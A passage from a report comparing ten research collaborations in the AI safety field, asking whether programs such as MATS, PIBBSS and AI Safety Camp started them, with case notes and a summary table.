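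MATS and PIBBSS helped once the collaboration had begun. Riechers joined MATS in early 2024 because he knew too little about machine learning, and he learned much of it from the people around him. Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate, and both said that PIBBSS had helped them start Simplex. They were still working together in August 2025, when Mahalingam interviewed them as co-founders in *Understanding intelligence* (2025). They now run a joint stream at MATS.

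Both organisations existed before the first ILIAD conference in August 2024, so ILIAD cannot have started either. If anything, the two groups helped to start ILIAD. Hoogland and Riechers led two of its five tracks, and the person who had connected both groups helped to organise it.

### Partners from MATS and AI Safety Camp

The best candidate for a lasting collaboration started by a program is that of Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood. They probably first worked together at AI Safety Camp, and about a year and a half later they were leading Dovetail's fellowship.

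The camp's 2022 project on modularity also lasted more than a year. Lucius Bushnaq wrote his account of the two years that followed for a fundraiser, but the team's follow-up grant is independent evidence that the work continued after the camp. It is less clear how many of the original team stayed for the full two years.

Both cases come from a camp where people work on a shared problem, which may not be a coincidence. Two people can tell from a good conversation that they find each other interesting, but over a three-month project they also learn whether they meet deadlines, admit mistakes and still want to talk after an idea has failed.

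Joint work from MATS is harder to trace. Johannes Treutlein, a former fellow, wrote a paper on self-fulfilling forecasts with three co-authors, but it is unclear whether they met through MATS or whether the four have worked together since. Most respondents to MATS's first alumni survey had met a research collaborator through the program, but the published results do not include how many still worked with that person a year later.

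Hoogland told Manifold that he and Marius Hobbhahn shared a tiny, cold office during MATS. They then started separate organizations, with Hoogland co-founding Timaeus and Hobbhahn founding Apollo Research. They may have encouraged each other, but a list of joint papers wouldn't show that. Hoogland also thinks that almost everyone in his cohort is still in the field in some capacity. He may be right, but he would be least likely to hear about the people who left.

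### Ten cases compared

Five of these ten cases involve joint work that lasted at least a year. In two of the five, the collaborators probably met through a program, AI Safety Camp in both cases.

| Case | How they first met | Best evidence | Main doubt | What the case still shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski and Garrabrant | Local meetup, 2013 | Demski's account, and a paper he wrote alone | They could have talked without a workshop | Old colleagues can still change each other's research |
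| Demski and Eisenstat | Through MIRI, by November 2016 | Demski's account; conversations that led to a post in 2026 | They publish separately | A paper can make clear what years of contact did not |
| Gillen and Chiang | Unclear; both at the 2026 residency | Joint post | Less than a year old | Six weeks can be enough for new theorems |
| Demski and Wyeth | Possibly at Carnegie Mellon, 2025 | Demski's account | No known joint work | Contact can continue for months after a workshop |
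| Wyeth and Hutter (AIXI Labs) | University | More than a year of joint work | No sign that a gathering started it | Programs can supply fellows and a legal sponsor |
| Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden (Timaeus) | Email, and perhaps university | About three years of joint work | MATS describes its own role | A mentor can become an early funder |
| Shai and Riechers (Simplex) | Through Gietelink Oldenziel and Marzen | About three years of joint work | Both already knew the theory and might have met anyway | Fellowships can help a partnership that has already begun |
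| Altair and Harwood (Dovetail) | Probably AI Safety Camp, 2024 | About a year and a half of joint work | They may have met earlier | A part-time online project can lead to a research group |
| The modularity team | AI Safety Camp, 2022 | Two more years of research, and a grant | The account supported a fundraiser | A camp project can outlive the camp |
| Treutlein and three co-authors | Unclear | Joint paper | MATS may not have introduced them | A former fellow can do theory with people outside the original stream |
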